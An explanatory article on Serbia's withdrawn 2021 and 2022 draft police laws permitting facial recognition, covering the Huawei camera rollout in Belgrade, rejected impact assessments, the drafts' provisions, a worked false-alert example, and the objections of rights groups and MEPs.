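# Serbia's withdrawn draft laws on police facial recognition, 2021 and 2022

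## Why did the Serbian police need a new law to use facial recognition?

The Law on Internal Affairs is a proposed new police law in Serbia. The Ministry of Interior, which runs the Serbian police, put drafts of it to public consultation in September 2021 and December 2022. Both drafts would have let officers identify people in public places from biometric data, which are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as the geometry of the face. The government withdrew both before they reached parliament. A third draft followed in April 2026.

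The interior ministry bought the cameras before it looked for a legal basis to use them. When the first draft law appeared, the ministry had already spent several years installing cameras in Belgrade with the Chinese company Huawei, and Serbia's data protection authority had twice rejected the ministry's paperwork for connecting them to facial recognition.

### From a camera to a name

An ordinary video surveillance system shows or records a scene, and a person has to work out who is in it. Facial recognition software automates this identification. It finds the faces in a frame, turns each one into a template (a string of numbers that describes the face) and compares the template with others in a database. If two templates are similar enough, by a threshold that the operator sets, the software reports a match.

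To find one wanted man, a facial recognition network has to measure the face of everyone who passes its cameras, because the software can rule a person out only after comparing their face with his. Critics use the term "mass biometric surveillance" for processing everyone's biometric data in this way, whether or not the police suspect them of anything.

The contents of the database also matter. Milan Marinović, the independent Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection (the Commissioner), told the broadcaster RFE/RL in 2022 that the police have a database of criminals and missing people, but that another exists for "just normal people", taken from their identity cards and passports. He wanted the two kept separate.

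In law, surveillance becomes biometric because of the software used, not the camera. Ružić (2024) explains in *Технологија препознавања лица и права и слободе лица* that a photograph or video of a person is personal data, but becomes biometric data only when technical processing makes it possible to identify that person uniquely. The processing can happen live or later, on stored footage. Ružić considers both risky, but not equally. Both can also miss the person the police want or point to somebody else.

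### The Huawei project

Serbia's interior ministry began talks with Huawei on a "Safe Society" project in 2011, by its own account, which appears in the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Analiza procene uticaja obrade na zaštitu podataka o ličnosti* (2019). The two sides signed a memorandum in 2014, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Biometrics in Belgrade*, a study by staff of the SHARE Foundation, the Belgrade digital rights organisation that later led the campaign against both drafts. A strategic partnership agreement covering wireless technology and "safe city" systems followed in 2017. RFE/RL traces the Belgrade system to a hit-and-run in the summer of 2014, when a driver killed a young man on Branko's Bridge and fled to China. Serbian police sent photographs of the suspect to their Chinese counterparts, who found him within three days with the help of surveillance technology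 that included facial recognition. The case may well have impressed Serbian officials, but it cannot have started the project, because the talks with Huawei had begun three years earlier.

In September 2017 the interior minister, Nebojša Stefanović, spoke on television about technology for recognising faces and licence plates. Ružić recounts that the ministry then denied the cameras could do this. In early 2019 Stefanović and the police director, Vladimir Rebić, announced 1,000 new cameras at 800 locations in Belgrade, along with face and licence plate recognition.

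When SHARE Foundation asked for the documents, the ministry replied that everything about the procurement was "confidential". Rebić had said on television that the police chose the locations after a broad analysis of crime in the city, but when SHARE Foundation requested that analysis, the ministry replied that no document contained the analysis or the locations. Huawei had disclosed more in a case study on its website, which SHARE Foundation's *Living under the watchful eye* describes. The company wrote that it had tested nine cameras at five locations and then installed 100 more at over 60 sites. It also claimed that the test cameras had successfully performed facial recognition. The page disappeared from Huawei's site soon after SHARE Foundation wrote about it, but an archived copy exists.

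The contract is secret, so the camera numbers come from official announcements, two assessments that the ministry sent to the Commissioner, and volunteer activists who walked around the city and mapped the cameras they saw. Gomez (2021), a Euronews reporter, met some of these activists in July 2021.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | 1,000 cameras, 800 locations | Announcement for Belgrade | SHARE Foundation |
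| July 2019 | 2,000 cameras | Stefanović's revised announcement for Belgrade | Belgrade Centre for Security Policy |
| September 2019 | 106 cameras, 61 locations | First phase, already in place | Belgrade Centre for Security Policy |
| April 2020 | 8,100 cameras | Planned total of all types | Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung |
| March 2021 | 1,055 cameras, 473 locations | Activists' count in Belgrade | Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung |
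| July 2021 | At least 1,200 cameras | Activists' count in Belgrade | Gomez |
| 2022 | About 2,000 cameras | Activists' count across Serbia | RFE/RL |

The figure of 8,100 includes handheld terminals and cameras on uniforms and vehicles, so it does not mean eight times as many street cameras as the minister first announced. It is also unclear how many of them the ministry had bought by then. RFE/RL wrote of 8,000 purchased cameras, while the ministry's document gave the number that the police would have at their disposal. The activists' counts are better evidence of what was on the street. In early 2021 the ministry's website listed only 243 camera locations, about half as many as the volunteers had found.

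### What the existing laws allowed

The ministry at first said it needed no new law. It relied mainly on the Law on Police and a 2018 law on police records, and their wording gave the claim some support. *Видео-надзор и заштита података о личности у Републици Србији* (Petrović, 2024), written by an official in the Commissioner's office, sets out the provisions. Article 52 of the Law on Police lets officers watch and record public places with video, audio and photographic equipment, in line with the records law. Article 13 of the records law lets the ministry make recordings with equipment that includes devices for recognising and identifying people, and use the recordings to find offenders and missing persons "on the basis of biometric data". Article 47 lists biometric data among the contents allowed in the ministry's video records.

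Serbian law did mention biometrics, but a newer statute, the Law on Personal Data Protection, required more than a mention. Parliament adopted it in November 2018, and it took effect in practice in August 2019. It closely follows the European Union's data protection rules. The police may process personal data only if they need to for their work and a law prescribes the processing. That law must specify at least the aims, the purposes and the data. The data protection law also requires safeguards for biometric data, which belong to a special category.

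Three civil society organisations (SHARE Foundation, Partners for Democratic Change Serbia and the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy) held the older statutes up to this standard in November 2019. Their main findings were these:

- No provision specified which biometric data the police could collect, from whom, with what equipment or at what moment.
- The records law defined video surveillance as a system for watching and recording a space and transmitting the signal. Recognising anyone was not part of the definition.
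- The records law named equipment for recognising people but never defined it, and allowed the ministry to collect only audio and video recordings with it.
- Article 52 of the Law on Police, the provision about public places, mentioned recognition only for licence plates.

The first point seems the hardest to answer, since it follows directly from what the data protection law requires. The others depend more on how a court would read some badly drafted text. (The two police laws did not even agree on how long officers could keep footage.)

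Parliament passed the data protection law without any rules on video surveillance because the Ministry of Justice had argued for leaving them to a separate law. No separate law followed. Parliament had also set the end of 2020 as the deadline for bringing other laws into line with it, but Petrović wrote that the work was still unfinished almost three years after that date.

The ministry also had to show that facial recognition was necessary, which a better-drafted law would not do by itself. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only if the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society. The organisations pointed out that the ministry had offered no figures on crime in Serbia and had not explained why fewer cameras, or cameras without facial recognition, would not be enough.

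### The ministry's impact assessment

Under the data protection law, any body that plans risky processing must also write an impact assessment, in which it describes the processing, weighs the risks to people's rights and sets out safeguards. Large-scale monitoring of public places always requires one. The Commissioner's office had already inspected the ministry in March 2019, after the announcement of the 1,000 cameras. It found that the ministry was not using facial recognition, had no legal basis for it and had not written an impact assessment.

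The ministry sent its first assessment to the Commissioner on 23 September 2019. According to the assessment, the first-phase software could already count people, spot abandoned objects, detect somebody entering a defined zone and search footage by an object's colour or direction of travel. The second phase was to add automatic facial recognition and cameras at more than 800 new locations over three years.

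The three organisations obtained the document through a freedom of information request. They gave the ministry credit for its section on technical security, which described an isolated network, logged access and different permissions for different users, but found nearly everything else inadequate. They could not tell whether the ministry was assessing the cameras it already had, the facial recognition it planned, or both. The ministry named only one risk, human error. It also wrote that police recording in a public place does not violate anyone's rights because it is a legitimate police activity, which, if true, would make the assessment pointless.

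The Commissioner reached much the same conclusion in an opinion of 12 November 2019. According to Ružić's summary, he objected that the ministry had not identified which surveillance system it was assessing, on what legal basis and for what purpose, or whether the system covered Belgrade or all of Serbia. He also found that the ministry had confused sources of risk, such as "human factor", with the risks themselves, and had not estimated how likely or serious any harm would be. SHARE Foundation's *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade* presented the opinion as confirmation of the campaigners' own findings, and the opinion did confirm their main point.

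The ministry submitted a revised assessment in April 2020, during the pandemic state of emergency. It was more specific than the first and alarmed critics more. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung study, the ministry now planned to run face detection on every person who walked through an area covered by the cameras, and to use the system for "profiling", a term it did not explain. The Commissioner rejected this version too. The ministry had still not delivered the project documents, and he noted that the government had no legal basis for processing biometric data from cameras in public spaces.

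In May 2021 a ministry official, Slobodan Nedeljković, told a parliamentary hearing that the facial recognition system was not in use, partly because of the Commissioner's finding on the legal basis. The ministry published the first draft law four months later.

### Cameras without software?

Toskić Cvetinović reports in *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia* that, since 2019, the government has consistently answered public questions by saying that it has installed cameras but has not acquired facial recognition software, and that it uses the system as ordinary CCTV. SHARE Foundation contradicted this in *Serbia* (February 2023), written for EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. It referred to "the purchase of facial recognition software Griffeye" as something that had already happened.

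The ministry's attempt to buy software from the Swedish company Griffeye is much better documented than the purchase itself. Griffeye's Analyze software helps investigators sort through images and video, particularly in child abuse cases. In April 2022 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) published a report that drew on the ministry's procurement requests. Biometric Update's *Serbian data protection authority criticizes alleged facial recognition forensics plan* summarised the report: the ministry had sought the software in 2021, meaning to deploy it right away, but had not yet bought it. RFE/RL likewise noted that BIRN had not confirmed a sale. In July 2023, however, *Digital Surveillance in Serbia* (Ristić, 2023) listed Griffeye as a tool that the ministry had held since 2021 and was actively using. That is hard to reconcile with the BIRN report, unless 2021 is the year of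 the request.

Proof of a purchase would not show whether or how the police used the software. Griffeye advertises the product as a tool for one user, not for a network of street cameras, though experts told RFE/RL that the company's software could in theory work with Huawei hardware. An officer could also run stored footage through the product, which would be biometric processing even without any live searches of crowds.

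Even without Griffeye, the government's denial is open to doubt. Ristić describes a Huawei analysis system, from the same family of equipment, that can recognise faces. Whether the ministry had "no software" may therefore depend on which Huawei modules and licences it bought, and the contract that would show this is confidential.

The evidence on whether the police actually used facial recognition is more consistent. The Commissioner inspected the ministry over its possible use at protests and found that it had not used any. RFE/RL found no cases at the protests or elsewhere in Serbia, although it did find that plainclothes officers had filmed protesters on a large scale.

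### How far a draft has to travel

In Serbia, a ministry normally drafts a government bill and opens the draft to public consultation. Anyone can comment, and the ministry can revise the text. The government then adopts the result as its own bill and submits it to the National Assembly, where deputies debate, amend and vote on it.

Neither draft got past the consultation stage. The government never adopted either text as a bill, and deputies never voted on one. The ministry had planned a three-week consultation on the second draft, with a closing date of 31 December 2022 according to SHARE Foundation's *Biometrics again in the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2022). Civil society organisations asked for more time, and the ministry agreed to an extension, which Ružić says ran through the New Year holidays.

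## What would the two drafts have allowed the police to do?

Both drafts would have let the police extract biometric data without a court order from the faces of people passing their cameras, and then search that data for particular people. The 2021 draft set very few limits on this. The 2022 draft set more, but the ministry spread them across the draft itself, a companion law on data processing, and an impact assessment that parliament would never have voted on.

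### The 2021 draft

The main provision was Article 44, on "data processing systems". Its third paragraph would have let the ministry use parts of its audio and video surveillance network to detect faces automatically and process biometric data from the face and body, according to *Komentari i predlozi Nezavisnog udruženja novinara Srbije na Nacrt zakona* (2021), by the Independent Journalists' Association of Serbia (NUNS). The eighth paragraph would have let the ministry connect its systems to those of other state bodies, the autonomous provinces, local governments and any other legal person, including private companies. It did not specify the bodies or the purpose. Article 44 also did not tie the system to any particular crime, and NUNS had the impression that it would run constantly. The ministry's earlier announcements had been about Belgrade, but this network could have covered the whole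 country, as SHARE Foundation's *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia* pointed out.

Article 57 added biometric recognition to the list of police powers. Under Article 71, as Ružić summarises it, an officer could use that power to find:

- the perpetrator of a crime that the state prosecutes on its own initiative (*ex officio*), without waiting for the victim to bring a case
- a person whom the police reasonably suspect of preparing a crime
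- a person for whom the police are searching.

Ružić objects that the article did not specify which biometric data the police would process and left the categories of people very vague. The last category looks the widest, since the police might be searching for a fugitive, a missing child or a witness.

Officers would also have had a lot of freedom to decide when to act. Article 58 let them use police powers on their own initiative and made them responsible for judging whether the legal conditions were met. As NUNS read it, an officer would not have needed an order from a prosecutor, a court or a superior, and would not have had to tell the person what was happening or why. Article 88 let the police gather information, including through the data processing systems, before they had any grounds for suspicion. NUNS gave the example of an officer following someone's movements on street cameras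 with no particular crime in mind. It thought the same could easily happen with biometric data, although Article 71, read strictly, should have ruled that out.

It was also unclear how much weight a match would carry in court. Serbian criminal procedure already has a step called "recognition", in which, for example, somebody picks a person out of a line-up or a set of photographs. The police carry it out on the order of a prosecutor or court. The Criminal Procedure Code does not mention recognition from biometric features of the face. NUNS could not tell whether the ministry meant the existing procedure or was using the word loosely. It also could not tell whether a match from the software would be enough without a written record.

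NUNS also compared the draft with the January 2021 guidelines on facial recognition from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which Serbia belongs. The guidelines' requirements include rules on how long the police keep recordings, how accurate the algorithm is and how its use can be traced afterwards. The only requirement NUNS found in the draft was a stated purpose. Article 158 would have let the minister decide by regulation how video surveillance was used.

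The ministry had not written an impact assessment for the draft either. Fondacija za otvoreno društvo (2021), the Open Society Foundation in Serbia, attended a public event in Belgrade on 17 September where ministry representatives were asked about the analysis behind the draft. They replied that it consisted of many documents, which were not available and which nobody had put together into a systematic whole.

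### Article 44 in the 2022 draft

The ministry kept Article 44's number and basic design. According to Amnesty International (2023), the article would have allowed the police to capture and automatically analyse people's biometric and other sensitive data in public spaces. One permitted use was remote identification, in which software identifies a person from a distance, without that person doing anything or necessarily knowing.

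Article 44 would also have given the authorities access to video feeds from other organisations' cameras, including private ones. The police could then have watched places where they had no cameras of their own, so a count of the ministry's cameras would have understated the system's reach. Access to a feed would not in itself have meant facial recognition on it, but the police could presumably have run the same software on the footage unless another rule prevented this.

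According to SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws*, the 2022 draft allowed an officer to use the software to identify someone only to find the perpetrator of an offence, or of a preparatory offence, that the state prosecutes ex officio, or to find a missing victim of such an offence. This is narrower than the 2021 list. For example, the police could not have used the software to find a missing pensioner with dementia unless they believed that somebody had committed a crime against him. But the draft did not limit the software to serious crime, since the state also prosecutes many lesser offences ex officio.

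### The companion data law and the impact assessment

The companion data law (the Draft Law on Data Processing and Records in Internal Affairs) and the ministry's new impact assessment together explained how the system would work in practice, which Article 44 did not.

Under the companion data law, the system would have kept photographs with biometric facial features for 72 hours after creating them. This would have applied to everyone whose face the cameras captured, so the police would have held a searchable record of people they had no reason to look for.

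According to the impact assessment, the software would produce these photographs by detecting faces while the cameras were recording and saving an image of each one. It would then extract biometric data from the image. The ministry presented a first version of the assessment on 13 May 2022. It then accepted many of SHARE Foundation's suggestions on security, and discussed a second version with civil society groups on 30 November, about a week after sending it to them. Ružić credits the 2022 assessment with identifying some significant risks and partly evaluating them, which the ministry's earlier assessments had not done.

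SHARE Foundation's *Komentari na Nacrt Procene uticaja radnji obrade podataka o ličnosti* (2022) describes large gaps that remained in the second version. For example, the ministry wrote that it could compare biometric data from the cameras with "existing" records, but did not say which ones. They might have included the identity card photographs that the Commissioner wanted kept separate from police records.

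The 72-hour limit was also weakened because officers could export data from the system to memory cards, discs, USB sticks and external hard drives. The ministry could no longer control who copied an exported file, and deleting the original after three days would not delete the copy. SHARE Foundation pointed out that somebody had already leaked footage of a collision outside the Serbian government building.

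The ministry scored each risk on a 25-square grid, with five levels of likelihood and five of severity. It labelled ten squares "negligible" and only four "considerable" or "unacceptable". SHARE Foundation proposed a grid with five negligible squares and eight in the top two categories, because the ministry's version allowed a very serious harm to be dismissed if it was unlikely. Even on this lenient grid, the ministry rated indiscriminate use of the facial recognition software and profiling as unacceptable risks. It then lowered both to "considerable", citing technical and organisational safeguards. SHARE Foundation accepted the original ratings but argued that nobody should try to manage an unacceptable risk. The safeguards were also rather general. They included background checks on job applicants and continuous training for officers, neither of which would do much to stop an authorised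 officer from deliberately misusing the system.

### Automated and semi-automated search

The 2022 proposals distinguished two ways of searching. In an automated search, the software would have compared faces with a list in real time as people walked past. The ministry restricted these searches to certain locations or persons, to be set out in "security profiles". Whoever wrote the profiles would have decided which places the software searched live, or whose faces it looked for.

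A semi-automated search would have let an officer look back through stored data in two ways. The officer could have run an unknown face from the system against the ministry's other databases to get a name, or started with someone the police had already identified and found out where that person had been.

The drafts' restrictions covered searches but not the collection of data. In an automated search for one person, the system would still have measured the faces of everyone nearby, and a semi-automated search would have been possible only because the system had already stored everyone's data.

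For identification, SHARE Foundation mentions only "an authorised officer" and the same offences in both cases. Collection and storage were ordinary police powers, so they required no court order. Identification was subject to the Criminal Procedure Code, which might have required a court's involvement. SHARE Foundation could not tell which of the Code's procedures would apply, and their conditions differ. In its comments on the assessment, it asked for a court decision before every use. It compared the searches to secret surveillance and to computer searches of data, for which the police already need a court decision.

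The Commissioner would have done most of the outside supervision. He could inspect the ministry, as he had done in 2019, and give his opinion on the impact assessment. SHARE Foundation considered approval of that assessment a precondition for going any further. These powers applied to the system as a whole and would not have required the police to notify a judge or anyone else outside the force before an officer searched for a particular person.

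### Why it mattered where the definitions were

The draft laws mentioned automated and semi-automated searches but did not explain the difference. The definitions were in the impact assessment, which was still a working draft.

Because the ministry writes its own impact assessment, it could later have dropped the restriction on locations or widened what counted as a security profile without asking parliament to change the law. The Commissioner could have objected, but deputies would have had no vote. The revisions between May and November 2022 improved the assessment but also showed how easily the ministry could rewrite it.

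A person challenging a search would have had a similar problem. If the law had confined live searches to specified places, an officer who searched elsewhere would have broken it. Because the restriction was only in the assessment, the officer's lawyer could have argued that his client had departed from an internal planning document but had still used a power the law gave him.

### An illustration: one passer-by

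The following example, including all its numbers, is invented to show how the searches would work. It does not indicate how accurate the ministry's software was.

If a woman with no police record had walked past a camera in central Belgrade, the software would have detected her face, saved a photograph and extracted her biometric data. Under the companion data law, the system would have kept the photograph for 72 hours.

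Suppose a woman walks through a place where the police are running an automated search. The software compares her face with a list of wanted people and finds no match, so no officer gets an alert. She never learns that the comparison took place. If the software wrongly matches her to someone on the list, an officer gets an alert and may stop her.

On Tuesday, the police investigate a robbery on the same street. An officer goes through Monday's stored faces and runs hers against the ministry's databases in a semi-automated search. A correct search finds no match if the databases contain only criminal records, but it returns her name if they include identity card photographs, even though she only walked to work. If the officer treats her as a possible suspect, he can then search other cameras for her face and reconstruct where she went.

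Now take the automated search on a larger scale. Assume that:

- it runs at 20 busy locations, with 25,000 face scans a day at each
- the list contains 1,000 wanted people
- the software wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons.

That makes 500,000 scans a day. Each scan involves 1,000 comparisons, which gives it about a one in 1,000 chance of producing a false alert, or about 500 false alerts a day in total. If ten people on the list also pass the cameras and the software recognises nine of them, the police get 509 alerts, of which fewer than 2% are correct. Software ten times as accurate would produce about 50 false alerts, and 15% of all alerts would be correct.

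The length of the list affects the number of false alerts as much as the quality of the software does. With 10,000 names instead of 1,000, the original system would produce about 5,000 false alerts a day. The choice of databases matters in a semi-automated search for the same reason. At the same error rate of one in a million, comparing one face with five million identity card photographs would return about five wrong candidates on average.

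The operator can reduce false alerts by requiring a closer match, but the software then misses more of the people the police want. Ružić discusses both kinds of error and cites the case of Robert Williams, an American whose wrongful arrest after a false match became public in June 2020. Officers could catch many of the mistakes by checking alerts before they act, but in the example above they would have to do so hundreds of times a day, knowing that almost every alert was wrong.

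### What changed between the drafts

| | 2021 draft | 2022 draft and accompanying documents |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the police could look for | Perpetrators of ex officio offences, people suspected of preparing a crime, anyone for whom the police were searching | Perpetrators of ex officio offences or preparatory offences, missing victims of ex officio offences |
| Types of search | No distinction | Automated and semi-automated, with definitions only in the impact assessment |
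| Storage of facial data | No time limit | 72 hours for photographs with biometric features |
| Court order for collecting data | Not required | Not required |
| Other organisations' systems | Connection to any public body or legal person | Access to video feeds, including private ones |
| Impact assessment | None for the draft | Working version, November 2022 |

The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Pushing and Pulling* calls the 2022 text a "slightly improved version" of the 2021 draft, which seems about right for biometrics. The time limit and narrower purposes were real changes, but neither altered the collection of everyone's facial data, the part that most resembled mass biometric surveillance.

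### Other disputed powers

Both drafts covered police work in general, so facial recognition took up only a few of their articles. In December 2022 the news agency Beta (2022) reported that the provisions that drew the most complaints were facial recognition and the right of police to enter private property without a court warrant.

According to Amnesty International, Article 116 of the 2022 draft would also have let the police disperse a group that had gathered "illegally" or whose behaviour could provoke violence or disturb public order. If people did not comply, officers could have chosen from 11 means of force, including dogs, horses, water cannon, chemical agents and electroshock equipment. Amnesty also objected to tear gas fired from drones and to water cannon loaded with chemical irritants and dye. Article 2 counted disobeying an order by sitting or kneeling as resistance. Together,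 these articles could have exposed people at a peaceful sit-in to force meant for riots.

In 2021, critics had worried more about the minister. NUNS wrote that he could issue binding instructions, which an officer could refuse only if obeying would be a crime. Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Draft Law on Internal Affairs opens up space for misuse* (2021) added that the ministry would no longer have to publish quarterly reports, and that hiring without open competition would become the rule. Journalists faced a more direct problem in Article 59, which banned publishing an officer's identity, and Article 355, which set the penalties. A statement by 27 organisations, Belgrade Centre for Human Rights' *The draft Law on Internal Affairs threatens a wide range* (2021), noted that officers would apparently wear codes of letters and numbers instead of their surnames.

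Article 25 of the 2021 draft would also have let the minister authorise other entities to use the name "police". The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy feared that he could give the name to an organised group that violently suppressed protests. The 2022 draft moved this decision to the police director but still did not say who the other entities might be. By then, as Amnesty International pointed out, cameras had filmed unidentified men in civilian clothes violently restraining protesters in several Serbian towns.

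## Who objected, on what grounds, and what did the government answer?

Digital rights groups, journalists, lawyers, opposition politicians and members of the European Parliament objected to the facial recognition provisions. Some would have accepted a tighter law, but SHARE Foundation opposed every use of biometric surveillance in public spaces. The government's public replies were mostly about safety in general and seldom addressed particular articles of the drafts.

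### The government's case

The ministry argued that facial recognition would help the police catch criminals. In the explanatory memorandum to the 2021 draft, which NUNS quotes, it predicted that automatic detection of faces and number plates would help prevent crime and lead to more solved cases and arrests. It also mentioned terrorism and kidnapping, according to European Western Balkans' *Withdrawal of the Draft Law on Internal Affairs in Serbia*. RFE/RL reported that in 2019 Stefanović had promised the police would know which street a suspect had come from, which car he had used and who had been in it.

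The argument for facial recognition is strongest for urgent searches. If someone has kidnapped a child, officers may have to watch hundreds of hours of footage, which software could search much faster.

Vulin, the interior minister in 2021, appealed to practice abroad. "The cameras that made London safe were attacked in Belgrade," he said in a statement published by Civic Space Watch (2021), a website that monitors civic freedoms in Europe. He added that when something good for EU citizens came to Serbia, critics called it repression. (The United Kingdom had left the EU in January 2020.) He also accused Western intelligence services of using agents in the media, NGOs and political parties to prepare violent protests. This accusation did not answer any of the critics' points about the draft.

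In December 2022 the Professional Association of the Police welcomed the second draft and warned against giving it "political connotations", according to Biometric Update's *Serbian rights group warns of implications in biometric surveillance act*. The association also noted that the EU had long been debating facial recognition, which was a more careful claim than Vulin's because debating the technology does not mean endorsing it.

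By then the government was presenting the law as a way to regulate the technology. The ministry had promised not to use the system indiscriminately. SHARE Foundation, cited in Masina.rs' *Proposed policing bill introduces biometric surveillance, searches without warrants*, counted seven consultations between officials and civil society from September 2021 to November 2022. When Prime Minister Brnabić withdrew the draft, with the agreement of Interior Minister Bratislav Gašić, the government said it wanted to "clarify all doubts" and wanted everyone to understand the law's intent. European Western Balkans objected that this explanation treated the dispute as a misunderstanding of the text.

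Commissioner Marinović held that facial recognition would stay illegal in Serbia until a proper framework existed. A law with limits is normally better than unregulated use, but on his view these drafts would also have authorised something the police could not lawfully do.

### Did the police need it?

SHARE Foundation published a position paper during the consultation on the 2022 draft. In the summary it later wrote for EDRi, it made five objections:

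- The ministry had not proved that it needed the system.
- Surveillance of everyone in a public space is indiscriminate and therefore disproportionate.
- The system processes large amounts of sensitive data before the police try to identify a particular person.
- This processing violates the right to privacy and seriously endangers other rights.
- Serbian authorities have abused technology without being held to account, and the public does not trust them.

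SHARE Foundation had already raised the question of necessity in its 8 December 2022 comments to the ministry. It asked what problem each use would solve, how the ministry would measure success, and whether existing police methods or something less intrusive would work. It conceded that Serbian law does not formally require the police to include a necessity test in an impact assessment. But it argued that the rest of the assessment makes little sense without one, because nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing what the police would gain.

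The ministry's general claims about crime did not answer these questions. NUNS noted that the 2021 memorandum contained no data on how well such systems prevent or solve crimes. The hit-and-run case shows that facial recognition can help find a suspect, but one successful search in China is weak evidence that Belgrade needed a permanent network.

Toskić Cvetinović, who heads Partners for Democratic Change Serbia, wrote that experience abroad showed an effect mainly on petty crime, and that cameras in public places do not deter organised crime. If so, the system would have the least effect on some of the offences that best justify it. But deterrence is only part of the ministry's case, and a camera that fails to deter a kidnapper might still help the police find him.

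Filip Milošević of SHARE Foundation told European Western Balkans that Serbia was already quite safe and had few terrorist attacks. This is a reason to doubt the need for a citywide system, though police in a safe country may still need an unusual tool in a few cases. A better-drafted law could limit the system to those cases, but there would still be no evidence that the tool works.

### Scanning everyone to find one person

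Milošević also rejected the ministry's promise not to use the system indiscriminately. He said the ministry either misunderstood the technology or was telling a false story, because the software has to process every face to find a match. The ministry seems to have been talking about whom officers could search for, and Milošević about whose faces the system would process.

Amnesty International objected on privacy grounds. It argued that surveillance requires reasonable suspicion of a particular individual, whereas the draft would have exposed the general public to it. People could not have opted out, and many would not have understood what was happening to their data. Amnesty applied the objection to both live and retrospective identification, and asked the government to remove the provisions on biometric surveillance and biometric data processing.

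How much a better-drafted law could help depends on whether even a brief scan is a serious intrusion. A law could require the software to delete a passer-by's facial template as soon as it failed to match, limit each search to a few streets and hours, and ban the 72-hour storage of photographs. Such a system would intrude much less than the one in the 2022 draft, but it would still scan people not suspected of anything, which Amnesty and SHARE Foundation considered unacceptable in itself.

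Ružić thinks that security and individual rights may be compatible, and that facial recognition might be justified in exceptional cases, with limits on time, place and scope and no room for police discretion. Marinović told RFE/RL that he would not approve a law until it properly protected ordinary citizens' data.

Former Commissioner Rodoljub Šabić called the wording of the 2021 draft the worst and broadest possible. He said the police could have used the software "whenever they want and in relation to whomever they want". The 2022 draft addressed part of that complaint by narrowing the purposes. But by February 2023 he had joined the call for a moratorium on mass biometric surveillance, according to EDRi.

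### Would the police follow the rules?

Andrej Petrovski, SHARE Foundation's director of technology, told RFE/RL that after consultations with the government, his organisation still believed abuse "isn't preventable". He cited a history of abuse of power in Serbia and a lack of accountability for it.

Milošević said police officers had accessed mobile operators' systems hundreds of thousands of times to see who was talking to whom and where they were, without ever asking for the court decision they needed. If so, officers might also ignore SHARE Foundation's proposed requirement for a court decision before every facial recognition search. The requirement would still be useful if the software refused to run a search without a recorded authorisation and an outside body checked the logs.

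NUNS worried about carelessness as well as deliberate abuse. It wrote that most privacy violations in Serbia came from the public sector, and cited a Privatisation Agency database that had exposed the personal identification numbers of all adult citizens. The 2021 draft would have let the ministry connect its systems to those of many other bodies, each of which could have caused another leak.

Some of the evidence about past surveillance concerns other agencies or tools. *Social Controls*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, describes the Serbian intelligence agency's use of spyware, which is stronger evidence about the state than about the interior ministry. It also cites investigative reports that law enforcement used Clearview AI, a service that searches for faces among photographs collected from the internet. This would be a use of facial recognition, but it would not show that the police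 had connected it to street cameras.

The ministry answered with the safeguards in its impact assessment, such as staff training and background checks. But the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy thought the 2022 draft would, overall, increase surveillance of the population and reduce opportunities for public oversight of the police. A better law could have expanded those opportunities, but trust would have taken longer to build because it depends on what happens when an officer breaks the rules.

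### Protesters and journalists

Many people feel able to protest because they are anonymous in a crowd. Amnesty argued that they might stay at home if they feared that cameras would identify them and lead to arrest or reprisals. Milošević said that in Serbia the police could compare the faces at a protest with a database of public employees and call in any they recognised for a talk, or identify business owners and send inspectors to them.

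The 2022 draft's limits on identification did not cover peaceful protest as such, but a protester who did not trust the police to respect those limits would still have had reason to stay away. Milošević thought the cameras could keep protesters away even if nobody used the facial recognition software.

Toskić Cvetinović writes that research has found a chilling effect from such technology in public spaces. Ružić points out that the extent of this effect is difficult to measure because people censor themselves. For example, researchers can't easily count the people who decided against going to a protest.

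NUNS raised a related problem for investigative journalists. The police could already obtain communications data, and under the 2021 draft they could also have followed people through public and private cameras. A source who avoided the phone and met a journalist in person might still have left a record. An explicit ban on using the system to identify journalists' sources and independent approval of searches would both have helped, but neither would have removed the record.

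Danijela Nestorović, a lawyer and opposition member of parliament, told Masina.rs that the police had "evidently" used biometric surveillance at environmental protests. European Western Balkans reported that people in Niš had received misdemeanour charges after protests, although they said no officer had identified them. This is suspicious but does not prove biometric surveillance, because officers could have recognised them from ordinary footage or social media.

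### Mistaken matches

Critics also feared that the software would lead the police to the wrong person. Toskić Cvetinović wrote that misidentification had contributed to wrongful convictions abroad and that algorithms had more often marked members of minorities as suspicious. Amnesty made a similar argument about people with darker skin. One of the studies Amnesty cited, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software that guesses a person's gender, so it is only indirect evidence about software that matches faces.

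Careful drafting could probably do more to meet this objection than any of the others. A law could require independent accuracy tests on different groups, make an officer check every match, and forbid an arrest based on a match alone. It would also need to limit the size of each search, as the example of false alerts showed. Greater accuracy would not help with the other objections, and it would make the system better at identifying protesters.

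### Letters from Brussels and appeals from elsewhere

Five members of the European Parliament wrote to Vulin on 27 April 2021, several months before the first draft. Viola von Cramon's *Open letter to Serbian Ministry of Interior on biometric mass surveillance* (2021) gives the signatories as Viola von Cramon-Taubadel and Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield (Greens/EFA), Andreas Schieder (Socialists and Democrats), Klemen Grošelj (Renew Europe) and Helmut Scholz (The Left). They called the technology unnecessary and disproportionate, "especially considering the low rate of crime in Belgrade", but their seven numbered requests were all for information. They asked about:

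1. the procurement process, the total cost and the technical specifications
2. any assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, and plans for an updated data protection impact assessment
3. the number of cameras bought and installed, the timetable, and any cameras outside Belgrade
4. whether the police used facial recognition or planned to, and what they would do about the missing legal basis
5. any data protection legislation expected in the next twelve months
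6. who received the data, how they processed it, how long they kept it, and who would maintain the cameras
7. plans to buy more such technology or to use the cameras elsewhere in Serbia.

Delbos-Corfield was more direct once the first draft appeared, calling on the government to withdraw the articles on biometric mass surveillance immediately, according to ANSA's *Serbia:NGO, concerns for law leading to 'total surveillance'* (22 September 2021). Diego Naranjo of European Digital Rights (EDRi) said in the same report that the draft would legalise intrusion into private lives "on an unprecedented scale".

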